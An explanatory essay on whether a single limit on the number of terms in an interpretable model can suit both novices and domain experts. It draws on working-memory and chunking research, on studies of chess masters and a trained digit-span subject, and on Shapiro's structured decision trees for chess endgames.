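# Whether one limit on model size can serve both novices and domain experts

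## What is a term budget, and why might it depend on the reader?

An interpretable model is a predictive model that a person can read and follow without a second program to explain it. Examples include short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and scoring systems. Scoring systems are the simplest of these and are common in medicine. The user adds up a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold.

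A term is one unit of a model that a reader must take in, such as a weighted feature, a condition in a rule, or a plotted curve that shows the effect of one variable. Designers set a term budget, an upper limit on the number of terms, so that people can understand the model. The usual reason for having one is that people can keep only a few things in mind at a time. But the same page of terms may amount to more things for one reader than for another. This possibility leads to the idea of an audience-relative budget, which depends on what the intended reader already knows.

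Suppose a hospital uses the following invented score to predict whether a patient with a severe infection will get worse overnight. A doctor comes to the bedside if the total is 5 or more.

| Finding | Points | Organ system |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 2 | Circulation |
| Fast heart rate | 1 | Circulation |
| High blood lactate | 2 | Circulation |
| Fast breathing | 1 | Lungs |
| Low blood oxygen | 2 | Lungs |
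| Needs extra oxygen | 1 | Lungs |
| High creatinine | 2 | Kidneys |
| Little urine | 1 | Kidneys |
| High potassium | 1 | Kidneys |

The printed sheet has only the first two columns. A patient reading it sees nine separate lines, some containing words he doesn't understand. An intensive-care specialist fills in the third column from memory and sees three questions, which are whether the circulation, the lungs, and the kidneys are failing. The nine terms therefore count as nine units for the patient but only three for the specialist. A budget of seven would force the designers to delete two lines, and the specialist, already well under the limit, would lose two measurements for no gain in clarity.

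### Where seven and four come from

*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) introduced a method for building short scoring systems, whose size it measures by the number of terms. It justifies keeping them short on the grounds that people can handle only a few "cognitive entities" at once, seven plus or minus two. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) turned that reasoning into a hard limit, restricting one version of its score for predicting death from sepsis to seven terms so that medical professionals could understand it quickly.

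*Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) limits its models to fewer than 20 features. This limit was based on guidelines from clinicians and on the manual scores already in use, which average 8 to 15 rules with one or two features in each. This limit and the previous one were both designed for clinicians, but they differ almost threefold.

The seven goes back to *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on perception and memory by the psychologist George Miller. He suspected that the number's repeated appearance was a coincidence. His firmer result was that working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks. The limit hardly depends on how much information each chunk contains. Information is measured in bits,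 where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a random English word about 10. People can repeat back about seven digits, or 23 bits, so if bits were the limit, they should manage only two or three words. In the experiments Miller reviewed, they managed about five.

A chunk is several items that long-term knowledge lets a person hold as one. Miller gave the example of a trainee telegraph operator, who at first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, then words, then whole phrases. He also described an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits (101 becomes 5). Smith drilled himself until he could hold 12 of the new digits, or 36 binary digits at three apiece. Volunteers who had studied a code for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected from the arithmetic. Miller's explanation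 was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the person loses the next group while working out the last one.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, lowered the estimate to between three and five chunks, with an average of about four. He argues that the older figure includes help from rehearsal and from grouping that the experimenters had not prevented. He also defines a chunk more strictly, as a set of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to whatever else the person is holding in mind. A reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" has only four chunks to remember.

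So both estimates count chunks, not raw items. Seven chunks equal seven terms only for a reader to whom each term is exactly one chunk. A seven-term limit is too strict for the specialist and may be too generous for the patient. Cowan excluded nonsense words from his evidence because an unknown word can take up several units by itself, and "creatinine" is close to a nonsense word for many people.

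The specialist does this grouping with a schema, an organised piece of knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person treat a complex thing as one element. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the example of a restaurant, an idea that includes food, money, furniture, buildings and many social customs but is easy to hold in mind. Similarly, the specialist's schema of a failing circulation lets her treat three lines of the score as one element. Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, complain that "chunk" has several incompatible meanings, and one of them has entered research on interpretable models. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which presents a computer model of how people read explanations, treats a single attribute and its value (alcohol, 10) as a chunk. By that definition, the specialist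 would face nine chunks, like everyone else.

Readers can group some features without special training. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024) discusses a system that uses nine features of a person's walk to look for signs of depression. Six of them are left and right versions of arm swing, stride height and stride length. Anyone can pair these, which reduces the nine features to six units.

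### Knowing the subject and knowing the model

The specialist's advantage comes from domain expertise, which is long experience of the subject the model is about. A novice is someone without that experience, such as a patient, a loan applicant, or a crowd worker in an experiment. Domain expertise is different from model literacy, which is knowledge of how models work. A data scientist with no medical training would see nine unrelated lines, as the patient does, but would know that the points simply add up and that a large weight does not prove a cause. The specialist may have domain expertise but little model literacy.

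Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that even a small model is readable only to people with both the relevant technical knowledge and the relevant domain knowledge. They cite a finding by Bell and colleagues on decision trees, which are diagrams of successive yes-or-no questions. When asked which feature mattered most, people tended to choose the one at the top, which is not always correct. Neither medical training nor a shorter tree would correct this error. A term budget that varies only with domain expertise therefore doesn't account for differences in readers' technical knowledge.

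### What the reader is trying to do

One reader may want to simulate the model, which means working out by hand or in the head what it will output for a given case. *Rules or Weights?* treats this as a standard task, along with the counterfactual version, working out how the output would change if the case did. Simulation puts little strain on memory when the sheet is on the desk, because the user reads a line, adds its points to a running total and moves on, and could do the same with thirty lines. Cowan left out experiments in which the display stayed visible during recall, because people can then refresh their memory as often as they like. His estimate of four is for people who can no longer see the material. Without the sheet, the specialist's three groups would help her recall which findings count but would hardly help with the points, since her training didn't teach her that lactate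 scores 2 and potassium 1.

Checking one decision takes even less work. A patient with low blood pressure, high lactate and little urine scores 5, and a reader needs only three of the nine lines to see why. Sokol and Vogt likewise observe that a reader can ignore most of a large decision tree when a single rule accounts for the prediction.

A limit seems most likely to matter when someone audits the whole model. An auditor has to compare the terms to judge whether they make sense together. For example, low blood pressure and high lactate can both come from a failing circulation, so a score that includes both may count the same problem twice. Sweller and colleagues estimate that people can handle only two or three items at once when they have to compare or combine them rather than just hold them in mind. This estimate is lower than Miller's or Cowan's, and probably more relevant to an audit.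 The specialist's three groups would also help her most in this task.

### The argument for an audience-relative budget

The case for letting the budget depend on the reader runs as follows.

1. Working memory has a limited capacity, and the limit is a number of chunks.
2. Domain experts have larger chunks in their own field than novices have.
3. The terms of a model about that field fall into those chunks.
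4. Therefore an expert can take in more terms than a novice, and a budget set for one will not suit the other.

Hardly anyone disputes the first half of step 1, but the second half is contested. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list published estimates of five, 6.4 and 6.5 units alongside Cowan's four. They also mention theorists who reject a fixed number and think people spread attention over everything present with varying precision. Capacity also depends on the kind of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, between four and five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. If plotted curves are more like cubes than words in this respect, the budget for curves should be smaller than the budget for rules, whoever the reader is.

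It is also uncertain whether the store is limited by the number of chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words. When people had to recall a list in strict order, four learned pairs were as hard as eight single words. When order did not matter, six pairs were as easy as six single words, which is what a limit on chunks predicts. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, then asked whether a familiar group frees any room for other items. The results suggested that groups of three words do, but that with pairs, long-term knowledge helped people reconstruct the pair from a faded trace and did not help them remember the rest of the list. If a specialist's memory worked as the results for pairs suggest, she would remember her familiar groups better than the patient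 does, but would have no extra space for a tenth term.

Step 2 has the strongest support, most famously from studies of memory in chess players. The size of the difference is harder to measure. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* estimates that one equation may present a novice with more than 12 interacting elements and an expert with only one. That count comes from analyzing the task, though, and Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, treats measuring chunks as a continuing problem. Nobody can yet establish that a given score amounts to, say, three chunks for a given specialist.

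Step 3 is the step about models themselves, and it has much less evidence behind it. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) argue that complexity depends on the reader's knowledge as well as on the material, and they call measures that ignore knowledge "largely useless". A plain count of terms is such a measure. But their evidence comes from teaching, where the material usually follows the way experts already organise the subject. A fitting algorithm picks terms because they predict well. It may keep potassium and drop creatinine, or give a weight that contradicts what the specialist believes about the kidneys, and then the model no longer fits her schema. Designers can make this less likely by choosing the most understandable feature when several are about equally useful, as the clock-drawing team did. Experiments are needed to show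 whether experts' chunks absorb a model's terms in practice. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) says the same of the whole attempt to turn Miller's limit into an answer to "how sparse?".

The conclusion in step 4 also depends on the task. A reader who only wants to add up points from a printed sheet has little to remember, so the budget may not depend on whether that reader is a patient or a specialist.

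### The rival idea

A more radical response is to give up the fixed cap for every audience and organise the terms well instead. Sokol and Vogt note that some models can, with caveats, stay interpretable at any size because a reader can take their parts separately, such as a tree that the reader follows down one branch, or a sum in which each feature contributes independently. Memory then limits only how much the reader looks at in one go, and the model's total length no longer matters. Printing the third column of the hospital score would be a small step in this direction, since it would give the patient the headings that the specialist knows from memory.

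However, printing a heading above a group of terms does not by itself make the group a single chunk in the reader's memory. Smith's volunteers studied their new names for the binary digits for ten minutes, and the names helped them less than long drill helped Smith. Similarly, the patient would know that three of the lines concern his kidneys but not why potassium belongs there. That may be enough for looking up one decision. But an auditor who suspects that two groups count the same illness twice has to hold both groups in mind together, so she still needs some limit on the number of groups, even if she no longer needs one on the number of terms.

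## What does expertise change in working memory?

The classic evidence on expert memory comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and searched about as deeply. But when he showed players a position for five seconds and then hid it, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly, while players below that level did much worse. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test to find out what the masters were holding in mind.

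### What the master remembered

Chase and Simon tested three chess players: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds, then had as long as he liked to set it up from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from published games, with 24 to 26 pieces in those from the middle of a game and 12 to 15 in those from the end. Chase and Simon made eight others by moving the pieces of real games to random squares.

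The master put about 16 pieces from a real middle-game position on the right squares at his first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With random positions the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real ones. Chase and Simon concluded that the master was recognising groups of pieces he had often met in play and study, and did not have a bigger memory in general.

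The master's memory also depended on how sensible the position was. Some of the games were between weaker players, and some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he couldn't make sense of these positions. When Chase and Simon switched to positions from master games that were not in mid-exchange, his score rose from 62% to 81%, and the beginner's from 18% to 33%.

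To count the chunks, Chase and Simon had to find where each one ended, so they filmed the same players copying positions that stayed in view. Pieces that a player set down after a single glance were rarely more than two seconds apart, so in the memory test they treated a longer pause as the gap between two chunks. The results supported this cutoff. Pieces within a chunk usually defended one another, stood side by side, or matched in colour and type, while pieces on either side of a long pause were related little more often than chance. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common kinds: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

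The table gives the results for real middle-game positions.

| | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct at first attempt | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces in the first chunk | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Pieces per chunk on average | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Chunks recalled | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The master's chunks were on average 32% larger than the beginner's, and he recalled 45% more of them. Chase and Simon had expected his chunks to be larger, but they had also expected all three players to recall the same number, because they assumed that working memory has the same limit for everyone. If experts do hold more chunks, designers can't work out an expert's budget by taking a fixed number of chunks and estimating how many terms fit into each.

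### Where the extra chunks came from

Chase and Simon offered two explanations. The master may have organised his chunks into a larger structure, which let him store more of them, or he may have worked out part of the position instead of remembering it. Towards the end of an attempt, the players placed pieces slowly, one at a time, often on squares where the pieces ought to stand, and the master did this the most. De Groot had pointed out that a player who simply sets up the average position from master games will get more than 44% of it right. Chase and Simon tried to exclude these guesses by ending the count at a very long pause followed by mistakes. But a master's guesses are often correct, so some of them were probably counted as extra chunks.

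In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) preferred the first explanation. They cited an experiment by Neil Charness, who found that tasks that normally disrupt short-term memory did not make players forget the patterns. This suggests the patterns were already in long-term memory and the master had some way of finding them there.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, tested the limit harder by showing players, from strong amateurs to grandmasters, up to five positions in a row for five seconds each. The players recalled a smaller share of the pieces as the number of boards rose, but the experts still recalled more pieces than the original chunking theory allowed.

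Gobet and Simon's explanation is that experts develop templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and some slots that the expert can fill quickly. A chess master who recognises a familiar opening knows at once where most of the pieces stand, and only has to note the few that vary from game to game.

On this theory, masters should hold fewer chunks than Chase and Simon counted, but much larger ones. When Gobet and Simon repeated the 1973 study in *Expert Chess Memory*, a two-second pause was still a good sign of where a chunk ends, but their masters' chunks were much larger. A later experiment compared physical boards with a computer display. In most cases players put back no more than three chunks, and masters at the computer put back up to 15 pieces in a single chunk. Picking up real pieces may have split some large chunks in 1973, although Chase and Simon reported the same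 results with spoken and written answers.

The later results simplify the case for an audience-relative budget. They suggest that experts can hold no more chunks than anyone else, perhaps three, which is close to Cowan's estimate. Expertise instead increases how much each chunk contains.

### Material that breaks the familiar pattern

The contrast between real and scrambled material also appears outside chess. Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment by Ben Shneiderman in which very experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled one. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about baseball were no better than others at recalling single sentences about a game, but they were better at recalling sequences of events, which they could relate to the aims of advancing runners and scoring. For models, this result suggests that a specialist may have no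 advantage in remembering one term by itself, and that her advantage would begin with terms she can relate to one another.

Experts usually remember material from their own field better than less experienced people do, even when it has been shuffled. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 45 studies that compared the two groups' recall of shuffled chess positions, bridge hands, lines of code, notes of music and similar material. The experts did better in 49 of the 55 experiments. Chase and Simon's results with random chess positions suggest that expertise doesn't help once the familiar arrangement has gone, but each of their three players tried to recall only four such positions.

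The advantage was modest. Across the 28 groups of participants (903 people) for which Sala and Gobet had enough data, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.29 when they allowed for small studies with weak results that had probably gone unpublished, which means that expertise accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall. Music had the highest correlation, 0.69. Sala and Gobet attributed this to the material, because some of the music experiments used only five notes with nine possible positions each, so even a random set would often look familiar.

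They explain the whole effect similarly, by arguing that shuffling sometimes produces a familiar pair or trio by accident and that experts notice more of these because they know more patterns. Gobet and colleagues describe a strict test of this idea. Critics had pointed out that shuffled chess positions keep some of the game's structure, such as having one white king and no more than eight black pawns. Gobet and Waters therefore generated positions in which every kind of piece was equally likely. They found that the experts' advantage shrank but did not disappear, as a computer program that learns chunks had predicted.

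A fitted model probably falls between a real chess position and a shuffled one, since only some of its terms will form groups that the specialist knows. If chess is a guide, she will keep only a small part of her advantage over a novice on the other terms.

### The runner who remembered 79 digits

Chess masters build up their chunks over many years, so the change is hard to observe. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, produced a similar change in the laboratory. Their subject, SF, was a college student and a very good distance runner. He listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them in order. After more than 230 hours of practice, his span had risen from seven digits to 79.

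For the first four days, SF mostly tried to rehearse the digits. He reached eight or nine and said he could go no further. On the fifth day he began to hear groups of digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added years and ages for groups that made no sense as times, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. Chase and Ericsson tested whether he depended on these codes. His performance fell by about 20% when they gave him only digits that he could not turn into running times, and rose by more than 25% when all the digits suited running times.

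However, the codes alone could not have taken SF to 79 digits. If he could hold seven items and each was a four-digit running time, he should have stopped at 28. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, attribute the rest to a retrieval structure, a fixed plan in long-term memory with a place for each item. Before each list, SF decided how he would divide it, for example into groups of four digits followed by groups of three. He later arranged these sets of groups into larger sets. At recall, he went through the plan and found a running time at each place.

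Another volunteer shows how much the plan mattered. She made up elaborate codes from dates and times (9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3.42 in the afternoon), but she grouped the digits as they came and never planned places for them in advance. She improved about as fast as SF at first, then stopped improving at about 18 digits, or four groups.

SF's working memory does not seem to have grown. When Chase and Ericsson switched him from digits to letters after three months of practice, he recalled about six consonants. He never put more than five digits into one code or, once his system had settled, more than four groups into one set. In another test, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling the digits. He lost only the last few, so the others must already have been in long-term memory. Chase and Ericsson put the reliable capacity of short-term memory at three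 or four units, with or without practice.

If medical expertise is as narrow as SF's skill, an intensive-care specialist who reads a model of loan defaults will need the same size limit as a novice. Practice with a particular model may matter as much as knowledge of the subject. A doctor who uses one score every night, in the same layout, could eventually learn a place for every line and know 40 terms by heart. A doctor who sees the score for the first time, to audit it, has the medical knowledge but hasn't learned where each line goes, so she may be closer to the volunteer with the dates.

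### Long-term working memory

SF's case led Ericsson to a theory that competes with chunking. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, argue that people can acquire skills that get around the basic limits of working memory. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch set out the theory of long-term working memory in 1995. They think that experts, as well as fitting larger chunks into working memory, store new information directly in long-term memory while they work, attach it to a retrieval structure, and retrieve it quickly when they need it. For a strong chess player, the structure is the board, which has a place for each of the 64 squares and also lets the player relate the pieces to one another.

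The limit on model size for experts depends on which theory is right. Chunks raise an expert's limit but do not remove it. If experts rely on long-term working memory, one with enough practice reading a certain kind of model may have no practical limit.

Ericsson and Kintsch used their theory to explain an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, who dictated chess positions to players one piece at a time, typically one every two seconds. Chess experts recalled more than 80% of real positions and no more than 60% of random ones. Their recall of random positions was still high, which would be explained if they had a separate place in memory for each square.

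Gobet and colleagues object that Ericsson and Kintsch's theory is too vague to test. When Gobet turned it into a computer program, the program recalled anything from 10% to 100% of both real and random positions, depending on the settings. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon also criticize the theory for predicting better recall of random positions than masters achieve. These criticisms conflict unless each concerns a different version of the theory, because a theory that fits every result can't also predict one that is too high. Gobet also helped to develop the rival theory of templates, and he and his colleagues accept that another program might represent Ericsson and Kintsch's theory better. Random positions are still a difficulty for it, though. If masters had a place in memory ready for every square, shuffling the pieces should reduce their recall after a five-second look much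 less than it does.

Gobet and Simon disagree less with Ericsson and Kintsch than they once did. They describe templates as large retrieval structures in long-term memory, so both pairs accept that experts can store some new information there quickly. They still disagree about how much experts can store this way and whether the material must first look familiar.

### Does a chunk leave room for anything else?

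The size limit for experts also depends on whether a chunk frees room in working memory for other items. Norris and colleagues' results for pairs of words put this in doubt, but four experiments in *How does chunking help working memory?* (Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer, 2019) suggest that a chunk does free some room. When people had a familiar group to remember, they recalled both that group and the items outside it better.

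In more recent experiments, though, people moved a first set of items into long-term memory to make room for a second set. For each item they recalled from the second set, they lost a fraction of an item from the first. A specialist who sets her circulation group aside while she studies the kidneys may have forgotten some of it when she returns.

The evidence for pictures is still mixed. *How does chunking improve visual working memory?* (Lin, Heisterberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses shapes that people remember better when the shapes line up to form an illusory figure. Some researchers think the figure takes up less storage than the separate shapes, but experiments have not settled the matter. *Dissociable online integration processes in visual working memory* suggests that grouping several objects has been confused with merging the parts of a single object. A model that consists of nine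 plotted curves would require grouping, so good results for merging would be no reason to expect that readers can combine the curves.

Knowledge may also help in a simpler way, by letting experts ignore what is irrelevant. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit*, differences between people in measured capacity come largely from how well they keep out distracting items, not from how many items they can store. A specialist who knows which lines of a score do not matter for her patient might therefore free up working memory without chunking. This would help her check one decision, but not audit the whole model, where every line matters.

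### From remembering a board to reading a model

None of these experimenters asked anyone to read a predictive model, so the application to term budgets is an inference and not a finding.

Reading a printed score may be most like the task in which Chase and Simon had chess players copy a position that stayed in view. The master's chunks were no larger than the beginner's. Both placed an average of two pieces per glance, while the amateur placed 2.8. But the master was faster, averaging 2.8 seconds between two pieces when he looked back at the position, against 3.5 for the beginner. The players said they were most comfortable looking often and keeping little in mind. Similarly, a specialist with the score on her desk might read it faster than a patient does, without taking in more of it at a time.

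Chunks should help her more in an audit, so it matters what a chunk preserves. Chase and Simon suggested that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, while the content stays in long-term memory. This works in chess because the master has stored the exact arrangement that each label stands for. SF's labels were less complete. "Near world-record mile time" is not enough to recover 3:49.2, so Chase and Ericsson concluded that he must also have had some other way to connect the label to the exact figures. In a later experiment, even expert runners who coded a four-digit number as a running time could reliably retrieve only the first two digits.

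A model's weights may be as easy to lose as those last two digits. Suppose the hospital score had given 2 points to each circulation finding and 1 point to each lung or kidney finding. If the specialist knows which three findings belong to each organ, she could remember the whole score as "circulation 2, lungs 1, kidneys 1". To score a patient, she only needs to add up the points. A patient with any two lung findings and any one kidney finding scores 3.

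In the current score, the weights differ within every group. Low blood oxygen scores 2 and the other lung findings 1 each, while high creatinine scores 2 and the other kidney findings 1 each. A patient with two lung findings and one kidney finding can score 3, 4 or 5, and the doctor comes to the bedside only at 5. So the specialist can't decide the case from the number of findings in each group. She has to consider the findings one by one, much as a novice does.

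The same holds for groups of any size. If a group has *n* yes-or-no findings that all carry the weight *w*, and *k* of them are present, the group adds *w* × *k* points. The reader needs only *k* to find this total, which has *n* + 1 possible values. If the weights differ, the reader needs to know which findings are present, and there are 2ⁿ combinations. For three findings, that means eight combinations instead of four counts.

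The specialist could save some of this effort by remembering a usual weight and an exception for each organ. Circulation findings score 2 except for heart rate, lung findings score 1 except for low oxygen, and kidney findings score 1 except for creatinine. She would then have three names, three usual weights and three exceptions to remember instead of nine findings and nine weights, which is still far more than three units. Template theory suggests that a doctor who had used many scores that award points organ by organ might do better, because she might have a template for each organ with slots for the weights. A specialist who knew just as much medicine but lacked that experience would not have those templates.

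A specialist might also guess the weights from what she knows about the organs, as the chess master put pieces where they ought to be. Her guesses would often be right if the score were sensible, but an auditor is looking for weights that are not. If the score mistakenly gave potassium 5 points, a specialist who relied on her expectations could remember it as 1 and miss the error because of her expertise. A novice with no expectations would not make that mistake, but he would also have no reason to find the 5 strange.

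How readers group a model's terms may depend on what they think the model is for. Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment by Eisenstadt and Kareev, who taught people go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and the same black and white stones. The players then saw one pattern twice, the second time turned on its side with the colours swapped so that nobody recognised it. When they thought they were looking at go, they recalled the stones that matter in go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku. When they thought it was gomoku, the advantage was reversed. Similarly, a specialist who takes the hospital score for a list of failing organs may group its lines by organ, while one who takes it for a guide to urgent treatment may put low blood pressure with low oxygen, because both need attention within minutes. Designers therefore can't work out how many chunks a model contains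 from the list of terms and the reader's profession alone. Even a reader with plenty of chunks may find a model of her own subject impossible to follow, as chess experts did with a correct decision tree.

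## Why could chess experts not read a correct decision tree?

The tree came from ID3, a program that the computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote in the late 1970s. ID3 learns from examples. Each example gives the answers to a fixed set of questions about a case, along with the correct verdict. The program picks the question whose answers best separate the verdicts, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each group until every group has only one verdict. It first builds a tree from a small set of the examples and checks it against the rest. If the tree gets any of them wrong, the program adds some of those to the set and builds a new tree from scratch.

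*Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) reports that experts couldn't read one of these trees. Donald Michie, who led an artificial intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, taught a course at Stanford in 1978 and asked his students to write a program for the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to recognise when the knight's side is lost in two ply (a ply is one move by one player), meaning that whatever that side plays, its opponent can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A master sees this almost at a glance. Quinlan, who was visiting Stanford, solved the problem with ID3 and went on to positions lost in three ply, in which the rook's side moves first. Masters need up to half a minute for these and occasionally get one wrong.

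The unreadable tree was the one for three ply. Quinlan worked out 49 attributes of a position for the program to use, and ID3 learned the tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds. The tree had 177 nodes, 84 of them tests and the rest verdicts. It ran five times as fast as the best search program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. But Michie reports that the tree was "completely opaque" to a chess master, who could not make sense of even small parts of it. Michie's laboratory had the same trouble with other chess trees, and his industrial associates had it with trees for finding faults in circuit boards.

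Michie doesn't name the master or say what he had to do with the tree. He also wasn't neutral, since he goes on to recommend RuleMaster, a commercial program developed in Edinburgh, for users who need models they can read. In a student report reprinted in Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers wrote that experts found Quinlan's tree too large and disorganised to memorise easily, which is a much weaker complaint than finding it meaningless. The students may have had a different tree in mind, though, since they describe it as sorting positions into won, drawn and lost.

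The three-ply tree had 84 tests, twelve times the budget of seven, so its size alone might explain why the master could not follow it. Shapiro's work is more informative because he compared trees of about the same size.

### Splitting the problem into named parts

Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, wanted ID3 to produce trees that people could understand. He and Tim Niblett developed a method called structured induction.

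1. A chess expert lists the questions that matter most for the verdict. With a programmer, he decides which of them a computer can answer directly from the board. Each of the others becomes a sub-problem, which he breaks down in the same way until the programmer can code every question that remains.
2. Starting with the lowest sub-problems, the expert supplies example positions with the correct answers, and ID3 learns a small tree. The expert then looks for positions that the tree gets wrong, adds them to the examples and runs the program again. If two positions have the same attributes but different verdicts, he has either made a mistake or needs a new or better question.
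3. When the expert is satisfied with a tree, he gives it a name. The tree above it can then use that name as a single question.
4. They repeat this at each level until they reach the original problem.

Shapiro also limited each tree to seven attributes and required the code for each attribute to fit on one screen. He kept strictly to the first limit, and when the code for one attribute grew to 55 lines, he made that attribute a sub-problem with its own tree. In effect, he had a term budget of seven per tree, with no limit on the size of the whole model.

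### A pawn one step from promotion

Shapiro's main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The pawn is one step from a8, where White can promote it to a queen. White should win unless Black can hold up the promotion or capture the new queen. There are 209,718 legal positions, and White wins 129,825 of them.

The top tree in Shapiro's solution asks five questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

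| Question | Verdict if yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to the promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control a8? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Is there a good threat of a delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

In a skewer, the rook attacks two pieces in a line and takes the one behind when the front one moves away. The skewer is delayed if the rook must first drive the king into line with the new queen.

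The questions about a simple delay and a delayed skewer each refer to another tree. The tree for a simple delay tests whether Black is threatening mate, whether the white king is in the pawn's way on a8, whether it is in check, whether Black can attack the king and the new queen at once, and whether moving the black king would uncover a check. The first four of these tests also refer to other trees, and two of those trees each refer to one more. The nine trees form four levels, and each tree has four to seven tests. Together they have 108 nodes, of which 49 are tests.

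Suppose the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and the rook on d4. White can't capture the rook, so the reader moves on to the tree for a simple delay. Black is not threatening mate, and the white king is neither on a8 nor in check. But if White promotes the pawn, the rook can move to d8, where the black king protects it, and attack the white king and the new queen together. White will lose the queen, at best in exchange for the rook, so the position is not won. Following every tree takes eight questions about the board, while a player who spots the double attack without the trees needs only the first two lines of the table.

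### The same problem without the hierarchy

Shapiro then removed the hierarchy, putting the 36 basic attributes into one pool and giving ID3 all 3,196 combinations of their values that occur in legal positions. He varied the program's settings to produce 50 flat trees, all completely correct. They averaged 95.6 nodes, about 12 fewer than the nine structured trees put together, and took about 15% less computation to run. But Shapiro considered them much harder to understand. If he was right, a cap on the total number of terms would have favoured the less readable model.

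The hierarchy also helped the program to learn. Shapiro needed 61 examples to produce the nine trees. When he gave ID3 the same 61 without the hierarchy, the flat trees classified about 72% of positions correctly on average, compared with about 62% for answering "won" every time. One completely correct flat tree took 175 examples. However, this result concerns how a program learns, and people might not need the same help to read a tree.

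### Who judged the trees readable?

Shapiro wanted trees that were "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and apply them mentally to any position. He rated the flat trees poor, the nine trees for the rook endgame excellent, and a structured solution for a simpler endgame, king and pawn against king, good. For the simpler endgame, a database supplied the correct verdicts instead of an expert. But he describes no experiment behind these ratings, such as asking players to classify positions with each kind of tree or to explain what a tree meant. The ratings seem to be his own opinion of trees he had helped to build.

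Shapiro reports the opinion of only one chess master, Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion. Shapiro's program could print the questions and answers that led to a verdict. Kopec compared three versions of this printout for one position and preferred the shortest. But all three came from the structured trees, so the results don't show what he would have thought of flat ones. He also knew the trees well, because he had supplied 263 examples to test and correct them.

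The repairs to the structured trees provide indirect evidence, suggesting that people could follow these trees well enough to mend them. When Shapiro had a complete table of correct verdicts, he found that the trees misjudged only 15 positions. With printouts showing where the reasoning had gone wrong, correcting all 15 took two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long. However, the people making the repairs had been working on the trees for weeks, and Shapiro reports no attempt to mend a flat tree for comparison.

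Shapiro also concluded that people can handle a tree if it has no more than about seven tests and is linear, which means that each question either settles the case or leads to just one further question. His results only weakly support the number seven, because all nine trees for the rook endgame kept to that limit and he could not compare them with longer trees for the same endgame. He did find the trees for the simpler endgame, one of which had ten tests, less understandable, but he thought the likely reason was their attributes, which had become cumbersome after many changes to fix single errors. Gordon and Schoppers, who also preferred linear trees, admitted that they knew of no evidence that people can't understand other kinds.

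### What the master's expertise could not do

The master who looked at Quinlan's tree probably understood many of its tests individually, since they described relations between chess pieces, but probably had more trouble with their order. ID3 chooses each test for how well it separates the examples, so a test for check can follow a test of distance even if no player would connect the two. If the order was the problem, the master faced familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, much like the players who had to recall scrambled boards.

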